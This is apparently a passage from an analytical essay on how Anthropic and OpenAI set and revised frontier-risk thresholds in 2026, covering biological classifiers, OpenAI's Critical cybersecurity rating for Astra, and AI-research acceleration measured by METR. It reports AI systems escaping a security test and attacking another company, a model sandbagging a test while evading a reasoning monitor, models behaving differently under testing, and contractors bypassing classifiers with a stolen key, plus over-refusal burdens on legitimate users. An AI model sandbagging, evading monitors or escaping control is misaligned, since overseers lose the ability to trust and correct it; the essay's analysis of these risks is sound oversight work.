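A year later the models were much closer to the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold by then covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model meets the new definition only if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and if the resulting weapon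 could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

The new wording defines the attacker and the obstacles they face more clearly, and it is harder for a model to meet. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The August Risk Report made a similar assessment of Anthropic's models. Taken literally, the old wording might therefore have covered models that the new wording leaves out.

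Anthropic says it made the change to track the threat better, and this may be right. A team could get a lot of help from a model with routine work and still need a specialist to design a new weapon. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts that replacing scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. Thezvi predicts that AI companies will rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should usually honour the threshold even then, because rules agreed in advance are meant to resist the excuses people find when they are rushing to release something. Thezvi also credits Anthropic with good release decisions so far.

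Anthropic's handling of the new threshold fits poorly with the 2025 standard, which required it to treat a threshold as passed unless it could show otherwise. The current policy asks Anthropic to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. When it released Fable 5.1 later in 2026, Anthropic held its judgement about novel weapons "with some uncertainty". In 2025, that much doubt about the lower threshold was a reason for stronger safeguards.

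The public model, Fable 5, kept strong biological safeguards anyway. It has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader classifiers, and it passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and legitimate researchers therefore bear much of the burden of the company's caution.

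### Eleven months without the classifiers

The cautious decision of May 2025 was not fully carried out. From then until April 2026, the biological classifiers did not block anything on the platforms where Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, but many of the companies could not have screened out even the kind of attacker described in Anthropic's lower threshold.

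The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so nothing reached the staff who review suspicious conversations. A more accurate uplift trial would have made no difference, because Anthropic had already chosen the stronger safeguards. In the injury-level formula, K is the proportion of harm that control prevents, and the classifiers contributed nothing to it for these users.

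Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search what people had written during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clear misuse, though a few conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would require sustained interaction.

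That is reassuring, but the search was another imperfect test. If there were three harmful conversations and Sonnet 5 overlooks half of all such conversations, it had a one in eight chance of missing all three. The red-teaming conversations are a larger gap. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors. If one of the 378 red-teaming conversations was real misuse by such a person, a random sample of 30 had only an 8% chance of including it.

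The discovery also led Anthropic to correct an earlier safety rating. In February 2026, with the classifiers still off, it had published a Risk Report that rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. That rating did not account for the contractors' platforms. In August, Anthropic raised it to low and said it was now more likely that other problems of this kind existed without its knowledge. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that an eleven-month gap in a critical control, which also stopped that control's logging, is serious whatever the outcome.

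A few contractors also got around the classifiers by exploiting a flaw in a vendor's platform to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key let them use the powerful Mythos Preview without biological blocking. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and stopped it within 90 minutes.

### Counting whiteflies and measuring uplift

An Arizona cotton scout also decides from a small sample, but can know in advance how often a 30-leaf sample will give the wrong answer. This makes it possible to calculate how a "cannot rule out" rule would change when a grower sprays. Under the usual rule, the grower sprays when 17 of the 30 leaves are infested. If the grower instead sprayed unless the sample ruled out, with 95% confidence, that the field had reached the threshold, the cut-off would fall to 13 leaves.

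| Leaves truly infested | Error | Spray at 17 leaves | Spray at 13 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | needless spray | 5% | 42% |
| 70% | missed infestation | 4% | less than 0.1% |

Few growers would accept this, because needless sprays kill predators and can cause the next outbreak. Accepting it makes more sense for a biological weapon, since a missed detection could lead to many deaths and a false alarm mostly inconveniences researchers. But Anthropic can't fill in a table like this one. It could have estimated the random error in its uplift trial beforehand, from the spread of scores in an earlier trial with Sonnet 3.7. But while entomologists could check their sampling method against what they found in commercial fields, Anthropic has no way to find out how often a model with an uplift of 2.8 would really be safe to release.

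Whiteflies also react to being counted, but they fly away from every scout, so scouts can learn to allow for it. A model that recognises a test may behave differently only for testers, who then have no normal behaviour to compare it with. A failed spray is also easier to notice than a failed classifier. Growers whose insecticide has stopped working find more whiteflies at the next weekly count, whereas Anthropic's contractors used its models for eleven months with the equivalent monitoring switched off.

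## False alarms and OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold

Anthropic's caution about biological weapons inconveniences legitimate biologists. OpenAI's caution about Astra in 2026 affected security staff, who use many of the same techniques as attackers to find weaknesses before attackers do. A false alarm about cybersecurity can therefore increase the danger of attacks by leaving some of those weaknesses unrepaired.

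### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cybersecurity thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. Before using the model widely in-house, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself taking harmful actions.

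A model reaches Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

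*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. The High threshold depends on automation, but a model might help human hackers enormously before it could replace them. The review also objected that OpenAI promised to "sufficiently minimize" risk without saying how sure it had to be, and it found no safety buffer, meaning a margin above the test results to allow for what testers missed. OpenAI accepts in the framework that test results are a lower bound and promises to account for the uncertainty, but it doesn't specify a margin.

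### How OpenAI rated Astra

In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test much like Google's skill challenges. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. The next month, OpenAI announced it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. This plan provided some of the margin that the review had found missing, because OpenAI would prepare safeguards before it was sure a model needed them. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

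On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It acted before settling the question, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

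Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is scored on the results. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also said it would rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The title refers to a break-in that July, when OpenAI's models got out of a security test and attacked another company.

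OpenAI settled the question on 1 September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first time it had given any model that rating. The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal, source code and common research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the results:

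- In a widely used browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and combined them to run commands on the computer outside the browser's protective sandbox. This took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.
- In a well-defended operating system, Astra found several more unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

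The benchmark scores were less useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write attacks on known browser flaws, but some of its answers may have come from its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead exploited a different one from memory.

Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents, so better elicitation may explain part of the difference.

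I think the evidence for treating Astra as Critical is much stronger than the evidence for calling the August warning a false alarm. Astra attacked one browser and one operating system without expert guidance, and tests can easily understate what a model can do. However, the Critical definition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has not said how many would be enough, so a strict reader could argue that two are too few.

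### Released under the old framework

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but had not done so. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the company as "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a further account of its safeguards, but it does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers legal compliance and did not replace the Preparedness Framework.

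The 2025 framework called for a halt until standards for safeguarding Critical models existed, but OpenAI continued some work on Astra while it was still developing them. OpenAI can argue that it met the old rule because it described the safeguards before releasing a Critical model. If it had written the standard in advance, outsiders could have used it to check whether the new safeguards were adequate.

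### What a false alarm costs

If Astra had turned out to be below Critical, OpenAI would have delayed a useful model unnecessarily. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no dollar figure. It also did not say when it would otherwise have released Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate the length of the delay.

Some of that burden had other causes. OpenAI began the two-week training pause after the July break-in, and its research systems needed better isolation regardless of Astra's rating. The ongoing burden of monitoring is easier to measure, and OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. The monitors also produce false alarms of their own. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

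Users pay as well. Security staff often write a harmless demonstration of an attack, called a proof of concept, to find out whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. They also simulate attacks on their own systems, which they call red-teaming. OpenAI measured how often its models completed such tasks with the default safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a less restricted setting for approved defenders:

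| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept attacks | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Most of the loss came before the Critical rating. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated only High, but its default setting already prevented nearly all of this work. The Critical rating had more effect on who could use the less restricted setting. At launch, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and it planned to add other approved defenders later.

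OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might also slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones with no obvious connection to security. Its announcement doesn't include an estimate of how often this would happen. An outside test of Astra's biology safeguards gives some idea of the trade-off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%.

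Even a monitor with a low error rate can block many legitimate users, just as a cotton grower who rarely misjudges a field can waste a large share of sprays if few fields need them. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 security tasks are malicious, and that a monitor stops 95% of the malicious tasks and 1% of the rest. It would stop 95 malicious tasks and 999 legitimate ones, so over 90% of the tasks it stopped would be legitimate. These figures are invented, but attackers are probably a small minority of any popular model's users.

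OpenAI accepts that its safeguards will block useful work, and it told users to expect more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that without safeguards the same abilities "could also make attackers more effective" (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

### What a missed detection costs

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes an attack program that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars. Nobody has yet used an AI model to cause any of these, so there are no measured losses for them.

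The Critical threshold covers development because a model can be dangerous before release. A model that can break into well-defended systems might attack its developer's computers or use them to escape. The developer may not notice quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the July break-in only a week afterwards.

A model could also cause a missed detection by deliberately scoring badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of cases. The same monitor caught nearly 100% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model doing this. Astra's cyber results were high enough to trigger the threshold anyway, but a low score from a similar model would be weaker evidence of safety.

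The two kinds of cost determine how sure OpenAI should be before it acts. Safeguards are worth adding when

chance that the model is Critical > cost of the safeguards / harm they prevent if it is

Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards cost OpenAI $500 million and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm from a Critical model. OpenAI should act once it thinks the model has a 10% chance of being Critical. But suppose the safeguards also keep defenders from fixing flaws, causing another $2 billion of losses. The total cost is now $2.5 billion, and OpenAI should wait until the chance reaches 50%.

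"Cannot rule out" means acting on a fairly small chance, which in cybersecurity makes sense only if defenders can keep most of their tools.

### Access for vetted defenders

OpenAI gives different users different versions of the safeguards. Astra's rating stays the same, but accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version than the default, and approved defenders get Daybreak Blue. The 2025 framework already allowed this. It lists "trust-based access" among the ways to show that a release is safe, on the grounds that the people who get the model will not use it for severe harm.

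Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity but must also turn on extra account security. Monitoring continues, and some requests remain off limits. On a separate test that includes work outside the programme's scope, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests even with Daybreak Blue.

In the invented example, if vetted access prevented 90% of the $2 billion in losses from unfixed flaws, the total cost would fall to $700 million. OpenAI should then act at a 14% chance instead of 50%. Good access for defenders therefore lowers the cost of a cautious threshold.

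How quickly defenders get access also matters. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, argues that defenders have a brief advantage before advanced tools become widely available to attackers. If so, a month on a waiting list could hurt a defender much more now than it would later.

Vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who steal an approved account or divide an attack into steps that each look legitimate. Vetting may also delay defenders, since a volunteer who maintains important free software may wait longer for approval than a bank with a security department. OpenAI has measured how many tasks approved users can complete, but it has not reported how many suitable defenders are still waiting or how many flaws they would have fixed.

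### Who makes the decision

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, oversees the framework. It reads a report on what a model can do and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more research. It then reads a second report on the safeguards and advises whether they are good enough for release. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject this advice, and a board committee provides oversight. For Astra, the leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

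Outside testers such as Irregular supply evidence, but OpenAI makes the final decision, and it loses money when a release is late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicted that the company would do whatever its leadership wanted, and that neither the advisory group nor the board would successfully object. The decision to delay Astra is some evidence against that prediction, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the leadership had to be persuaded.

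The staff who run the process may also have changed. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### If a competitor goes first

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

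OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards do less good once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This corresponds to a lower K in the injury-level formula, where K is the share of damage that treatment prevents. A safeguard that blocks thousands of legitimate users is harder to justify if the attackers have already moved to another model.

Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework. It noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but could now release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released one. The critical review criticized this clause less than most of the framework. It said that an explicit exception might make it easier for OpenAI to admit to inadequate safeguards, but expressed doubt that the company would stay more protective than its rival.

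Being more protective than a careless competitor is also a low standard. If the competitor stops 40% of harmful requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 90% to 50% and still meet it. The condition on overall risk protects more, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. OpenAI added safeguards with Astra.

Anthropic has made a related argument in its policy, quoted by Axios, that if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". On that view, one harm of a false alarm is that a cautious company falls behind its rivals. OpenAI's delay lasted only weeks, so it is a weak test of the argument.

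### Needless sprays and needless safeguards

Entomologists know the effects of needless spraying because they have compared sprayed and unsprayed plots. The closest parallel to Astra is the Arizona trial in which acephate killed the whiteflies' predators. Security staff resemble those predators because they remove flaws that attackers would otherwise use. Vetted access is an attempt at the selectivity that Arizona growers got from newer insecticides.

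OpenAI could measure more of the harm from false alarms than it has. Its task-completion rates show what the safeguards prevent a model from doing, but not how many more flaws stay open as a result. If more organisations qualify for Daybreak Blue than OpenAI can admit at once, it could admit them in random order and compare how quickly the early and late groups fix flaws. The late group would serve as a comparison, much like part of a field left unsprayed. OpenAI could not run a similar trial to measure the harm from missed detections.

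Repeated false alarms might lead a developer to loosen its threshold over time, because users complain the same day about a needless block, while usually nobody finds out when a block prevents an attack. A grower's false alarms are harder to notice, because the field has few pests after a needless spray and the spray seems to have worked. Some British farmers sprayed oilseed rape needlessly for years.

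There is little direct evidence yet that false alarms have led AI companies to loosen their thresholds. OpenAI dropped its medium-risk limit in 2025, before it had rated any model High for cybersecurity, so false alarms about cyber ratings can't have been the reason. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both redefined thresholds after models came close to them, but each gave a reasonable explanation for the change. OpenAI later concluded that its warning about Astra was correct.

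OpenAI says it will keep adjusting Astra's safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It can do that with more accurate monitors and faster vetting, without changing what counts as Critical. If the new framework raises the Critical threshold above models like Astra, OpenAI should have to show that the danger was smaller than it thought. Complaints about blocked work would not be enough to justify the change.

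## Changing definitions of Anthropic's AI research threshold

Three months after releasing Astra, OpenAI had still not published its promised new framework. Anthropic revises its policy far more often. It has done so eight times since 2023, and five of those revisions added or changed a threshold for AI that can do AI research. A model that can do AI research could help build a better one, which could help build the next, and the other dangers in the policy might then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them.

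### From copying itself to junior research

The first policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Anthropic looked instead for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. A model that could do this needed ASL-3 safeguards, which the company later applied to Claude Opus 4.

In October 2024 Anthropic demoted autonomous replication to a checkpoint. Reaching it would no longer automatically trigger ASL-3, but staff would test the model further and speed up their work on safeguards. The company explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now believed these abilities, at the level first chosen, did not call for ASL-3. It did not cite a test or an incident that had changed its mind.

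In *My reading of Anthropic's ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted*, a critic had already complained that Anthropic was treating the threshold as only a warning line while the policy still defined it differently. The critic accepts that the old threshold may have been too low and that no model had crossed it, but argues that the company should raise a threshold officially before acting as though it had. Anthropic's update log partly supports the complaint. In it, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with tests it thought were better, although one reading of the policy required an amendment first.

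The October revision also dropped the sixfold compute buffer and added the first threshold for AI research, which covered models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic said it added the threshold because progress might outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks, and because a model that could automate AI research might soon automate research in other fields.

In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two, to make clearer which abilities needed more than ASL-3. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

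The split added an earlier trigger, since automating a junior researcher is a much smaller step than greatly speeding up the whole field. But the same revision dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic said that the promise added needless complexity because abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Without it, the company could reach one level before deciding how to recognise the next.

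### The end of the promise to pause

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the lower level, AI R&D-4. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that ruling out that level was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

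Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. The new threshold covered AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. One sign of this would be AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Anthropic had committed to hold back a dangerous model until safeguards were adequate, whatever other companies did. The rewrite also ended that commitment. Anthropic argued that pausing would be dangerous if less careful companies carried on, and that a company that stops can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it based the change on a forecast about its competitors.

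Two narrower promises to delay replaced the old one:

- If Anthropic has a model past the AI research threshold, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety and delay until it does.

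Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases but has not promised one.

Critics regard Anthropic as a cause of the race it describes. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned the company for racing to build AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic's argument is sound if its rivals would carry on without it, but every leading developer can make the same argument, and none will stop if they all accept it.

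### What has to double

Readers of the February policy noticed that compressing two years of progress into one could mean either that AI doubles the pace at which models improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic said it meant the first. It said this did not significantly change the policy's substance, although the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes".

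The two readings are far apart. In the policy's example, training compute and better methods each bring a threefold gain a year, and doubling the pace turns the combined ninefold gain into an 81-fold one. If training compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the rest:

81 / 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

So researchers would have to find three years' worth of better methods in one year. They would need to work more than three times as fast, because testing ideas also takes computing power, which AI doesn't supply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally to research, so finding methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, estimates roughly ten times after allowing for the easiest discoveries running out, and calls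 the figure very uncertain.

If the threshold is interpreted in terms of productivity, Anthropic may have crossed it by the summer. Kwa (2026), also of METR, used a report that the company's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

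The February wording was ambiguous, so Anthropic had a good reason to fix it. The reading it chose also fits the original sentence better, because "two years of AI progress" describes progress rather than effort. But that reading also gave the company more time. Under the other one, it might have had to declare the threshold met within months.

### The July 2026 definition

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of these is true:

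1. Its models could fully substitute for all of its Research Scientists and Research Engineers at competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
2. There is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" aggregate AI capabilities progressing at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

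Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays the same. Suppose that the easy discoveries run out, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, and AI tools bring it back up. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, yet models improve no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the pace might stay level. It wants to detect the start of a runaway process and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

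That reasoning is fair for a threshold about acceleration. But a company that needed AI just to keep up its old pace would depend heavily on its models, and its staff might understand less of their own research. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings covers some of that danger.

The July revision probably didn't decide the public result, though its timing looks suspicious. The new definition took effect a week before 15 July, the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold. Under that definition, doubling the speed of research with AI was no longer enough by itself to meet the threshold, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company also denied that its research was yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

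### Just below two

Anthropic's February Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the small staff survey that Anthropic mainly relied on, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

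*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the August report's conclusion that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

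In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

On the same day, METR published a wider study of Anthropic's progress up to October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power, including scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models themselves.

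Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The last column below applies each estimate to the policy's ninefold example and does not measure Anthropic's real growth.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with before | Yearly gain, if ninefold before |
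|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 65-fold |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 27-fold to 470-fold |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times | 22-fold |
| Rates that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times | 17-fold to 729-fold |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR found that most of the other analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the choice of analysis matters at least as much as the uncertainty in the scores. The estimate of 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. All the estimates mainly concern tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended work may be slower.

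METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. The policy requires Anthropic to compare its pace with the fastest extended progress it made before AI contributed much, while METR used the average over 19 months, part of which was fairly slow for Anthropic. If the fastest stretch was 20% quicker than that average, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

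Progress in AI models can speed up even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People can invent a method like that without help from AI.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave those polls little weight, but their estimate is close to what Cotra's model requires.

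The condition about further acceleration is harder still to check. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz still credits the company with allowing the investigation, and thinks Congress should ask for the full version.

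METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The reason is serious, because publishing a way to accelerate AI research could worsen the danger the threshold exists to limit. But outsiders still have METR's conclusion and few ways to test it. Cotra, who also had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

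### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic reached its own conclusion days later, in the documents for its public share offering. Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on how its current models had performed.

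The day before that last filing, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The filing and the card can both be correct, because the second route counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, researchers have already finished the work that caused it. The soybean aphid threshold also relies on a forecast, and entomologists published the growth rate they used. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share.

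Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. A company selling shares has to warn investors about serious risks, so legal caution may partly explain the disclosure. Even so, Anthropic could have waited until a released model clearly met the definition. Its decision not to wait is evidence against the suspicion that it would keep redefining the threshold to avoid meeting it.

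### Six weeks' delay

The policy doesn't require a pause when Anthropic meets this threshold. The company plans instead to:

- pursue ambitious research projects on security
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or models
- test systematically whether its models have dangerous tendencies
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them
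- publish its progress, subject to outside review.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it used an automated system to meet its jailbreak goal for biological and chemical weapons on 6 October, nearly three months early.

The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it concludes have crossed this threshold. It has not yet identified any. The promise for when Anthropic is in the lead also covers highly capable models it will develop imminently, so that promise could already apply, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

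On 30 November, twenty days after the filing, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The policy had not required the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

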